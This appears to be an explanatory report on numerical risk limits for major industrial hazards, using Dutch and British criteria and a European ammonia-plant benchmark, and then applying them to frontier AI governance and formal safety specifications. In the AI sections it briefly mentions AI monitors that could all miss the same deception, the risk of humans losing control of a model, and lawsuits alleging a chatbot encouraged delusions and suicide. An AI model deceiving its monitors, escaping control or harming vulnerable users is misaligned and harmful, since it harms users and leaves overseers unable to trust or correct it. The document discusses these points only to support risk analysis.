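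ODRU's policy is to group hazardous companies on industrial estates, away from homes. On the estates meant for the most hazardous companies, a company's 10⁻⁶ contour may extend beyond its own land only over public greenery, water or roads. The extra distance from homes lowers both the risk from each company and the residents' total risk. But grouping the companies also puts them closer together, which makes domino effects more likely.

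British practice also does not add up all the risks a person is exposed to. HSE's framework applies to the risk from "a particular hazardous activity". HSE wants that risk assessed as a whole, including both sudden injuries and long-term illness, and for each group exposed. In principle, though, someone living near three companies' sites could be at the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for each of them. Few places are likely to come close to this, because most activities are far below HSE's limits.

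### One dangerous job and several workers

An employer can meet an individual limit by dividing a dangerous job among more people. Suppose a full-time job has a risk of death of 1 in 500 a year, twice HSE's limit for workers. If four people each do it for a quarter of the year, each has a risk of 1 in 2,000 a year, which is within the limit, but the expected number of deaths is unchanged.

Safety specialists call this "salami slicing". HSE's *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment* was meant to expose this kind of mistake. It uses 26 case studies to illustrate common faults that the Health and Safety Laboratory found in industry's risk assessments.

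HSE's hypothetical worker, who has fixed hours of exposure, is one defence. HSE also expects most precautions to apply however long anyone is exposed. For example, if good practice requires a guard on a machine, it must be fitted even if someone uses the machine for only a few minutes.

Dividing the work is sometimes justified. Four workers may think it fairer to share a danger than to leave it all to one of them, and sharing it also reduces the total harm if the harm to each person rises more than proportionately with exposure. But the job itself is no safer, and the employer should still have to take any reasonably practicable precaution that would have been required for one full-time worker.

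## Whether a calculated risk should decide or only inform

An operator can sometimes meet a risk limit by redrawing the site boundary. Hiring a different analyst may also work, because regulators compare the limit with an estimate of the risk, and competent analysts can produce widely different estimates. This matters most where the estimate decides the case, as it does under the Dutch individual risk limit. European researchers have measured the disagreement by asking several teams to assess the same plant.

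### Several teams, one ammonia plant

In the first exercise, from 1988 to 1990, eleven teams assessed an ammonia store. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) reports "very large differences" between their results, whose causes nobody could analyse in enough detail. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, one team planned to analyse the plant twice with its own software, once quickly with standard settings and once in depth. The Dutch environment ministry would run the quick version independently, to see how much results differed between two users of the same method. The exercise did not cover F-N curves.

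The second exercise, called ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001 and aimed to find the causes. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes the plant studied, which had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten pressurised tanks for 100 tonnes each, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. Seven teams, including HSE and the Dutch research organisation TNO, received the same documents and could visit the site and question its staff. Each team then analysed the plant with its own methods. One counted the independent safety barriers against each accident, and the other six calculated probabilities.

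All the teams identified the most important accidents, but their frequency estimates differed by factors of up to about 25,000, partly because they had understood the task differently. For a break in the main feed pipe, one team counted 10 metres of pipe and another 1,000. The organisers therefore specified the pipe lengths, hours of use and number of deliveries, and asked for new estimates.

| Accident | First estimates (per year) | Highest ÷ lowest | With common assumptions | Highest ÷ lowest |
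|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 50 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 25,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that the spread between the teams' estimates had mostly fallen to a factor of 10 to 100. That is true of the pipes, but for the truck's tank the spread grew, because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold. For the unloading arm, one team caused most of the difference. It had added three causes of failure for which there was no data, such as a truck driving off too early, and its guesses about these contributed more to its estimate than the one cause that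 had data.

The teams also disagreed about what an accident would do. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that its entire contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed that 40% of the roof would fail. Estimates of how far away the gas could still kill people if a ship's tank ruptured in calm weather ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. The share of ammonia that evaporates when it spills onto water was poorly known, and the teams' assumptions ranged from 8% to 60%.

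They did not even agree on how deadly ammonia is. Hourtolou (2002), in *ASSURANCE ASSessment of the Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, the account of the French team, gives the formulas. The French threshold treats 6,200 parts per million for 30 minutes as an exposure that kills 1% of people. The Dutch and Finnish teams used

Pr = −15.6 + ln(C²t)

where C is the concentration in milligrams per cubic metre (about 4,400 in this case), t is the time in minutes, and Pr is a score on which 5 means that half the people die. The same exposure scores about 4.6, which means that a third of them die. The usual formula in another team's software gives about half.

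### What the spread would mean for a house

Five teams produced comparable maps of individual risk. The table gives the average radius of their contours. The last column shows whether a new house 1,000 metres away would meet the Dutch limit of 10⁻⁶ a year, assuming the contours are circles.

| Team | Radius of 10⁻⁵ contour (m) | Radius of 10⁻⁶ contour (m) | House at 1,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 565 | 1,325 | refused |
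| 2 | 125 | 925 | allowed |
| 3 | 1,310 | 1,676 | refused |
| 4 | 545 | 820 | allowed |
| 5 | 530 | 1,150 | refused |

Team 3 puts the resident's risk above 10⁻⁵ a year and team 4 puts it below 10⁻⁶, so their estimates for the same house differ by more than a factor of ten.

Six teams drew F-N curves for the plant. At a frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year, the curves gave between 20 and 2,000 deaths, or between 20 and 200 without the most pessimistic team. The Dutch line allows 10 deaths at that frequency, so every team found the plant in breach. The organisers had invented an unrealistically dense population near the plant, which makes this agreement less impressive.

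A steep criterion line magnifies such differences between analysts. The lowest curve is at four times the Dutch limit at 20 deaths, and the highest is at 40,000 times the limit at 2,000 deaths. Against HSE's shallower upper line of 10⁻²/n, the same two points are at one-fiftieth of the limit and twice the limit. In Britain, therefore, the choice of analyst could have determined whether the plant appeared to exceed the limit.

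### Whether the F-N curve is the less certain figure

Individual and societal risk are calculated from the same list of accidents, but an error in one accident's frequency can affect one more than the other. At the house discussed earlier, a resident's risk is 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ a year, mostly from a fire and about a seventh from a much rarer tank rupture. If the rupture is ten times as frequent as estimated, the resident's risk slightly more than doubles, to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. But if only the rupture can kill 100 people, the F-N curve at 100 deaths rises tenfold. Hourtolou makes a similar point about risk contours, which even out some of the uncertainty because they combine rare, severe accidents with smaller, likelier ones.

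Frequency estimates for the rarest accidents on the curve are also harder to check against experience. If each of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites had one tank with a one-in-a-million chance of rupturing each year, the country would see a rupture about once in 700 years. An accident with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year at each site would happen somewhere in the country about every seven years, which is often enough to expose a bad estimate.

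An F-N curve also depends on population data, and a very large death toll usually includes people far from the plant. Lauridsen and colleagues note that the gas concentration and its effect on people are more uncertain at long distances.

These are good reasons to expect the right-hand end of the curve to be the weaker estimate, but the ASSURANCE results do not clearly confirm it. At 10⁻⁵ a year, the area inside the individual-risk contour varied between teams by a factor of 110 and the death toll by a factor of 100. Without the most pessimistic team, the factors were about 20 and 10. This comparison is rough because an area and a death toll are different quantities, and the invented population may have affected the death toll. The contours also disagreed more at 10⁻⁵ than at 10⁻⁶, which is farther from the plant. The risk close to the plant may depend more on leaks from pipes and loading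 arms, whose frequencies the teams had struggled to agree on. The risk to a resident near the fence is therefore uncertain too.

### The case for judgement

Hourtolou concluded that the results still varied too much to support a coherent policy, and that the main cause was the analysts' own judgement. Hourtolou proposed examining the barriers between a fault and an accident instead, which the public might also find easier to follow. But Lauridsen and colleagues found that counting barriers could rank the accidents completely differently from calculating probabilities, mainly because a count ignores how reliable each barrier is.

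*Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Abrahamsson, 2002) examined about twenty risk analyses in Sweden, which had no standard method, and found that their models and assumptions varied greatly. Abrahamsson called comparing such results with a fixed target "a fairly arbitrary exercise" unless the analyst also describes the uncertainties. Calculations are more trustworthy for comparing options. If an analyst overestimates every valve's failure rate tenfold, the calculation will still correctly rank two designs that differ only in their number of valves. Although their frequencies differed, the ASSURANCE teams mostly agreed on which accidents were the most likely, and all six that calculated probabilities agreed on the least likely. A calculation can therefore help an operator decide which hazard to tackle first even when it cannot show whether the site meets a limit.

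HSE takes a similar view of its own figures. It offers numerical criteria "for informing decisions", and only for a few kinds of risk, such as the risk of death. Operators must follow good practice whatever the calculated risk, so an error in the calculation is less dangerous than if the number were the only test. HSE also wanted different regulators to decide consistently, but added that "consistency does not mean uniformity".

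In 1991 the president of the Health Council of the Netherlands, which gives the Dutch government scientific advice on health, set up a committee to examine the government's risk policy, including the 1989 document *Premises for Risk Management*. The Council's *Risk is more than just a number* (1996) argued that a government cannot judge a risk separately from the benefits of the activity. It also pointed out that risk analyses often leave out indirect harm, such as job losses after a serious accident, which can be the most important part of the damage. It recommended that officials and analysts agree on a profile of several characteristics, which might include the training of a plant's operators as well as the probability of death.

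The committee still saw a place for limits. It distinguished "strategic" problems, which are large, long-lasting, uncertain or important to society, from "operational" ones. The development of Rotterdam's port was strategic, and noise insulation for houses beside a railway was operational. For operational problems, it suggested three approaches: strict standards, weighing risk reduction against its cost, and supervised self-regulation. A permit for one more filling station is presumably operational, so a fixed limit could apply to it. But a risk contour cannot settle whether the country should run its cars on LPG at all, which is a different kind of decision.

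### The case for a binding number

A binding limit lets people plan. A builder can check the risk contours before buying land, whereas if officials judge each case, the builder may have to wait for their decision. A binding limit also means that two families at the same calculated risk are treated the same, even if one lives in a town with a persuasive developer.

The strongest reason to let a calculated risk decide is probably the pressure on local politicians. A municipality that approves 200 homes near a chemical plant gets the homes within a few years. If the plant has a serious accident once in 100,000 years, the chance that it happens during a four-year council term is 1 in 25,000. Almost every council that takes the risk will therefore seem to have been right. A duty to give reasons does little to change this, because a shortage of housing is always a plausible reason. A national limit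 lets the council refuse without having to win the argument each time.

Non-binding criteria can also become almost binding in practice, without rules as precise as a law would need. British law does not set HSE's figures, but Stanley and colleagues report that companies with their own criteria usually have to show that these are at least as strict as HSE's. They also found that some companies got the arithmetic wrong. A common mistake was to think that if a risk of 10⁻⁵ a year is tolerable for one person, ten people may each face only 10⁻⁶. An individual limit does not depend on the number of people, so a company that made this mistake could pay for a safety system it did not need.

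But a binding limit gives people more reason to look for a favourable estimate. At the ammonia plant, a developer who hired team 4 could build 820 metres away, while residents who hired team 3 could object to anything within 1,676 metres. If a calculated risk is to be binding, the law also has to specify how to calculate it.

### One prescribed method

The Dutch do this by prescribing the calculation in national regulations. By 1999 a government committee had published *Guidelines for Quantitative Risk Assessment*, known as the Purple Book, which the ASSURANCE teams used as one of their data sources. Common rules can remove much of the disagreement, as the shared assumptions did for the 10-inch pipe.

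A rule that requires everyone to use the same software also has to fix the inputs. *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion* (Gant, 2025) reports an exercise in which 21 teams predicted the gas concentrations measured in field trials of the 1980s and 1990s. At any given distance, the predictions were spread over as much as one or two powers of ten around the measurements. Several teams used the same model, and in most cases their predictions still differed.

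A prescribed method also makes a calculation easier to check, because the inspector mainly has to check whether the analyst followed it. *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment* (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007) describes a third European exercise, in which national authorities in central and eastern Europe were asked to review one existing risk analysis because inspectors' opinions of the same study may also differ.

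Prescribing the inputs to a risk calculation does not make the result accurate. If the rules put the frequency of a tank rupture at 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year and the true figure is 5 × 10⁻⁶, every analyst will underestimate it tenfold. This shared error may do more damage than disagreement among analysts would, because independent errors partly cancel out across a country, whereas a shared one puts houses too close to every such tank. Lauridsen and colleagues list parameters prescribed by regulators among the possible sources of bias in a risk analysis.

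Standard figures can also weaken the incentive to improve a plant. Two of the ASSURANCE teams took their frequencies entirely from general data and ignored the site's own safety measures. An operator who installs a better shut-off valve gets no credit for it under a method like that. When officials revise the method, risk contours can move across existing homes even though nothing at the plant has changed.

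A prescribed method is still the better choice where a limit is binding, since residents and builders need one answer. The regulator should then assess the limit and the method together. A limit of 10⁻⁶ with pessimistic failure rates may protect people as well as a limit of 10⁻⁷ with optimistic ones, so neither limit is a good guide to safety without its method. The regulator also needs a separate programme to compare the standard figures with real accidents, because checking compliance with the method cannot reveal errors in it.

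### Why the individual figure became the firmer one

Britain and the Netherlands both treated individual risk more strictly than societal risk, but the reliability of the estimates can explain only part of this. The Dutch government refused permission for homes on the basis of an individual-risk contour, which depends on the same failure rates and gas models as the F-N curve used for societal risk. If it had distrusted the calculations, it should have hesitated to use the contour too. When it stopped requiring the F-N calculation in 2024, it complained that the curve was abstract and ignored useful safety measures, but it kept the contour.

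Legal form seems more important. An individual limit can be drawn as a line on a map, so anyone can see which side a building is on. An F-N curve depends on everyone living near the site. Suppose a site is just under the criterion line and ten developers each want to build 20 homes nearby. Any one of the projects might be acceptable alone, but together they would push the site over the line. Legislators would have to decide whether to refuse the last developer, make all ten build less, or make the plant pay for more safety. They would also have to protect a plant that complied when it opened and breached the line only because other people moved closer. They could write such rules, but an individual limit needs far fewer of them.

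The difference also fits Jongejan's view that societal criteria concern efficiency rather than equity, because officials can reasonably weigh criteria of that kind against costs and benefits.

Politics probably widened the difference. A strict societal limit would have restricted building around busy ports and existing plants, where land is valuable and many people already live. In Britain, some sites were already above HSE's criterion, and the chemical industry had objected to very strict criteria. A reference value or a guideline let both governments acknowledge the danger of large accidents without having to close plants or stop building near them.

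## Risk limits proposed or enacted for advanced AI

Laws and company policies on advanced AI describe catastrophes by their death toll or by the capabilities a model would need to cause one. They rarely set a maximum tolerable frequency for such events, which the British and Dutch limits pair with the number of deaths.

### The 2024 proposal for risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reviewed limits from aviation, nuclear power, shipping, rocket launches and the transport of hazardous materials. They asked how such limits might apply to "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. AI policy uses several kinds of threshold, which they separate by what each one measures:

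- A compute threshold refers to the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.
- A capability threshold refers to what the model can do, such as guide someone through making a biological weapon.
- A risk threshold refers to the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. It might forbid a release that raises the chance of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a given number of percentage points.

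Only the risk threshold resembles the limits in British and Dutch safety policy. The other two are more like the tonnage thresholds in the Seveso Directive, which apply based on how much chlorine or LPG a site holds, regardless of the chance of a leak.

Koessler and colleagues point out that a company accepts some risk whenever it releases a model, even if it has not set a numerical limit. Setting a threshold in advance would make it harder to accept whatever level of risk analysts later found. It would also put cyber-attacks and biological weapons on one scale, so that a company did not accidentally treat one far more strictly than the other. Regulators would not have to prescribe safety measures that might soon be out of date.

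They mainly doubt whether anyone can estimate the risk. There are few past accidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists. Companies would also have a reason to underestimate the risk. One remedy they suggest is to divide an attack into steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, and to give each step to a different assessor.

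This makes manipulation harder, but errors in the estimates for each step multiply. If an attack has five steps and each has a 0.1 probability of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the whole attack succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. If the true probability for each step is 0.2, the attack succeeds 32 times as often. The teams that assessed the ammonia plant disagreed by more than a factor of 32 about some accidents, even though they had failure records for pipes and valves.

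Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. They mainly recommend using the thresholds indirectly. A company would choose a tolerable risk, work out how a model's capabilities could lead to harm, and find the capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the threshold without added safeguards. It would then test its models for that capability, which is easier than estimating the risk each time. A company could also compare a risk estimate directly with the threshold, but an estimate above the threshold might only require it to notify its board or the regulator, or to run more tests. HSE came to use its societal criterion in much the same way, as a signal for closer attention.

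The threshold must also specify which harms count, where, and over what period. American launch regulators replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million, roughly their sum. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest counting harm anywhere in the world over 12 months, but concede that a biological weapon may take years to develop. A one-year limit could therefore miss harm that a model makes possible after the year ends.

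They describe individual and societal thresholds in other industries but do not propose values for AI. They also summarise the difference as whether a scenario kills one person or several. This is misleading, because a person's individual risk includes the chance of dying in a large accident. The overlap could be important for AI, since the chance of a global catastrophe would add to everyone's individual risk.

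### The EU code and the company frameworks

At a summit in South Korea in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which they would regard a risk as intolerable. They could define the thresholds by capability instead of probability, and capability has since become the usual choice.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces, follows the same approach. Developers that sign it must define "risk tiers" for each large-scale risk in terms of what a model can do, and may add risk estimates. They may release a model only if they judge each risk, and the overall risk, to be acceptable with a safety margin. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate can be qualitative, such as "moderate" or "critical". The code's example of a quantitative estimate uses the placeholders "X-Y%" for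 probability and "X-Y EUR" for damage.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but must do so in advance, which prevents them from adjusting their tolerance when a release is due. This protection is limited, because the code lets a developer update its framework if it records what it changed and why.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has three tiers for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the middle tier if it gives a novice meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of several risks, including humans losing control of a model, but the framework sets no maximum probability. OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a tier. If it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold,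 it may treat the model as if it has, which gives some protection against poor estimates.

OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis of the company's approach. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". This resembles ALARP but lacks the legal test of gross disproportion and the fixed upper limit. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after a model called Astra came close to the framework's critical threshold for cyber-attacks. The rewrite may make the rules stricter, but OpenAI can change its own limits, whereas a chemical company cannot change the government's limit when its plant gets close to it.

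*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework at 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The developer had promised to bring risks to an "acceptable" level but had not defined that level. The assessors wanted it to state the most risk it would accept in each area, ideally as the probability of a given number of deaths or amount of damage.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that capability thresholds mostly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect circumstances such as who might misuse the model. A model that only vetted laboratories can use may have the same capabilities as one that anybody can download but pose very different risks. In this respect AI policy is closer to the Dutch attention areas, which depend on an accident's effects, than to the F-N line they replaced.

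### More than 50 people in a single incident

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as the model giving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon.

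New York's RAISE Act has the same definition. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports.

HSE's 2001 criterion also uses the number 50, probably by coincidence, since an earlier version of the Californian bill put the figure at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. HSE's criterion is a point on the F-N graph, 50 deaths at most once in 5,000 years, whereas the American definition sets a threshold of 50 casualties without specifying a frequency.

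Suppose one model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing an incident that kills 60 people, and another has a 1 in 1 million chance. The first risk is 50 times HSE's limit, and the second is 1/200 of it. Under SB 53, only the word "material" could distinguish the two, and the definition sets no numerical threshold for it.

This is less of a defect than it would be in a licensing rule. According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The definition determines what they must address, but it does not prohibit risks above a certain level. However, this means a company can comply by describing its own risk tolerance, which the EU code also lets companies choose.

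| | Large accidents | Maximum frequency | Maximum yearly risk for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE (2001) | 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 (public) |
| Dutch rules before 2024 | 10 or more deaths | 10⁻³/n² a year (reference value) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| California and New York | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | none in the definition | none in the definition |
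| EU code | tiers each developer defines | none in its commitments | none in its commitments |
| OpenAI's framework | more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage | none stated | none stated |

OpenAI's wording mentions only deaths, although the company also uses the framework to comply with SB 53. An incident with 40 deaths and 20 serious injuries would meet California's definition but fall short of OpenAI's example. The framework covers "severe harm" more broadly, so OpenAI might include such an incident anyway.

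### Deaths that happen one at a time

A single death can still trigger a duty to report. The EU code gives a developer 10 days to report that its model led to someone's death. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the incidents that developers must report in California include death or bodily injury from a loss of control or from the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). If a chatbot encouraged a user's suicide while working normally, that would probably not count as either a loss of control or a theft.

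Other law deals with such deaths after they happen. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. A court can decide whether the company broke the law, but the suits do not set a limit on the risk to which a user may be exposed.

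Koessler and colleagues argue for concentrating on large incidents because they think thresholds for developers are most justified where one event could do large-scale harm and no other business, such as one that built a product on the model, can be held responsible. The second condition can also hold for single deaths, since some developers run their own products, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

The industrial limits might not cover these deaths either. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and raises each user's risk of death by 10⁻⁶ a year. No user's added risk exceeds the Dutch individual limit, and the Dutch societal limit does not apply because it covers only accidents that kill at least 10 people, while these deaths happen separately. But the chatbot would cause about 1,000 deaths a year. A limit on total expected harm, like the one for rocket launches, would cover this case.

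This risk would be hard to measure. If 1 in 10,000 of those users would die by suicide in a year without the chatbot, that would be 100,000 deaths, and ordinary variation between years could hide an extra 1,000. Vulnerable users may also face a much higher risk than the average user, as the tenants with faulty boilers did.

### Whether the industrial numbers transfer

Koessler and colleagues find that most regulators who need a numerical risk limit copy one from another industry or country. Many have settled on 10⁻⁶ a year for individual risk, so a legislator could find a precedent for that limit. Regulators have not reached similar agreement on large accidents. In a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year, a factor of 100,000.

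Extending the lines to the catastrophes that worry some AI researchers makes the disagreement much larger. This table continues the British line with a slope of 1 and the old Dutch line up to the death of everyone alive.

| Deaths | British line (10⁻²/n) | Dutch line (10⁻³/n²) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year | 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year |
| 1 million | 10⁻⁸ a year | 10⁻¹⁵ a year |
| 8 billion | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² a year | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year |

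The British line would allow human extinction once in 800 billion years, almost 60 times the age of the universe. The Dutch line would allow it 80 billion times less often.

No assessment could verify either figure. The arithmetic behind the FAA's 87,000 flights without a failure would require about 550 billion years without a catastrophe here. American aviation guidance allows failures that prevent a safe landing at most once in a billion flight-hours, and designers can support that figure by combining the failure rates of separate parts instead of waiting for a long enough safety record. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, and any one of them is enough to land, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours.

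*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that AI systems are not made of components that can be evaluated independently. Three AI monitors that learned from similar data could all miss the same deception. A persuasive calculation might also be wrong. If there is a one in a million chance that the argument for a system's safety contains a serious flaw, and the system would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, the risk is 10⁻⁹ a year, or 800 times the British figure, before counting the risks the argument covers.

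Individual limits err in the opposite direction, because they are too lenient for events that would kill everyone. Each person's annual risk from such an event equals its annual frequency, so the Dutch limit of 10⁻⁶ a year would allow extinction once in a million years, or 8,000 expected deaths a year. HSE's upper limit for the public would allow it once in 10,000 years. Few people who support those limits for residents near a chemical plant would accept them for the whole species.

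HSE intended its criterion only for a single major industrial activity, and its later guidance added up the deaths under the line only as far as 1,000, an eight-millionth of the world's population. Applying the line to frontier AI would also allow a worldwide technology only as much risk as one chemical works. Even if frontier AI were allowed as much risk as all 1,400 British major-hazard sites combined, the limit for extinction would be once in about 570 million years.

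Large expected benefits could be an argument for a much looser line. Suppose AI saved 100,000 lives a year through better medicine. Counting only people now alive, a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ would cause no more expected deaths than the lives AI saved. That is 10 million times the risk the British line allows. But this calculation leaves out future generations, and the risk would fall on people who may gain nothing. Shipping regulators have weighed deaths against benefits, using company revenue to measure the latter. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI because revenue can miss benefits like scientific advances.

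The numbers are therefore most useful at the low end of the graph. People can at least use evidence to discuss a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths, though the evidence for AI is still poor. Extending the lines to extinction mainly shows that the resulting limit would depend almost entirely on the choice of slope, which is a matter of judgement even for chemical plants.

### Other ways to set a limit

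*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that the public decide on acceptable failure rates for high-risk uses of AI, and that standards bodies turn those rates into technical rules. It reports that no major jurisdiction has taken this step. Uses such as medical triage have no accident record from which to take a rate, so public consultation would have to create a consensus on what is acceptable.

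Statistical testing could work well where failures are frequent enough to count. For example, about 3,000 independent trials without a failure would show with 95% confidence that a triage system fails in fewer than one in 1,000 cases, provided the test cases resemble those of its real patients. Such testing gives little information about the risk from rare attacks, because an attacker looking for the system's weaknesses will not choose cases at random.

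Developers and regulators could also limit the increase in risk over a baseline. European transport rules follow a similar principle, that a new system should be at least as safe as existing ones. Koessler and colleagues favour this approach for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyber-attacks, but want the increase measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in fatal heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks.

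Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect if the baseline moves with each release. If each new model may add 10⁻⁵ a year, relative to the models already on sale, to the chance of an attack that kills 50 people, 20 releases would use up HSE's allowance even though each one passed. A fixed baseline, like OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, avoids this. But someone would then have to divide the total allowance among competing developers, much as Jongejan tried to divide a national budget among Dutch roads.

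A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It lets a developer explain more than a single estimate does. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for such documentation before any large training run of a certain type continues, but acknowledges that it is hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. Ziosi and colleagues add that a safety case cannot rule out unknown dangers and may create a false sense of safety. A safety case also still needs a limit to define "safe enough". Some supporters would have the developer argue that the probability of a catastrophe is below a set threshold, which again raises the problem of choosing and checking the number.

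OpenAI has since proposed that developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each successive limit. One measure of progress would be perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Common limits would weaken the excuse that a competitor will release something just as dangerous, which Koessler and colleagues feared could make every company reckless. The proposal does not set the thresholds, and perplexity does not translate directly into a number of deaths. But outsiders with access to a model could measure its perplexity, whereas nobody could check that a developer had kept the risk of extinction below 10⁻¹² a year.

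## Writing both limits into a formal AI safety specification

Testing can show that an AI system rarely fails at ordinary tasks, but not that it will cause a disaster less than once in a million years. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers use a mathematical model of an AI system's surroundings to prove that the system meets such a limit. They compared this with bridge engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

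### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically what happens after the AI system acts. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check whether the system meets the specification, and produces a proof or a probability bound that outsiders can audit.

For a system that sets drug doses, the world model would describe how patients respond to the drug and how hospitals use the system. The specification might cap the probability of a fatal overdose, and the verifier would try to show that the system stays below the cap.

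Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. World models range from an opaque learned simulator to models that experts have fully audited or proved consistent with the laws of physics. The weakest verifiers run ad hoc tests. A verifier near the top of the scale gives a "sound" bound, meaning the true probability of failure within the model is never higher than the stated figure.

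They want society to be able to set a "societal risk curve", the yearly frequency of harmful events of each size. If size means the number of deaths, this curve is a criterion line on an F-N graph. Their definition also requires the specification to encode "societal risk criteria", ideally chosen by collective deliberation. They do not propose a particular curve or a separate limit on each person's risk.

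One example of an AI safety specification is a rule that the system never acts in a way that harms a human. A probabilistic version could limit the chance that the system causes any death at all in a year. If that chance were at most 10⁻⁶, no individual's risk could exceed 10⁻⁶. But if a million people used the system and their risks were equal and independent, each person's risk could be at most about 10⁻¹², a millionth of the Dutch individual limit. The rule would still allow an accident with 1,000 deaths once in a million years, 1,000 times as often as the old Dutch societal risk line. Because the rule is too strict about scattered deaths and too lenient about large accidents, there is a good case for writing separate individual and societal limits.

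### Work on the proposal since 2024

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding tools for this kind of proof, with a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme had planned to pay a specialist team to develop AI for the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general models were improving so quickly that such a team was no longer worth funding.

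In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme plan of May 2026, Ammann moved £18 million from that work to the mathematical tools. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in late 2027. Ammann also thought countries had become less likely to reach a timely agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper".

Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. One type of specification in the plan sets an upper bound on the probability of harm, compared with doing nothing. Ammann wants research on how the people affected could deliberate over acceptable risks, but does not say whether the bound should apply to each person, to large accidents or to both.

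### The two limits as constraints

Let Dᵢ be the event that the AI system causes person i's death during a year, and let F(n) be the expected number of events a year in which it causes n or more deaths. The two limits are then

P(Dᵢ) ≤ a, for every person i

F(n) ≤ C(n), for every n to which the criterion line applies

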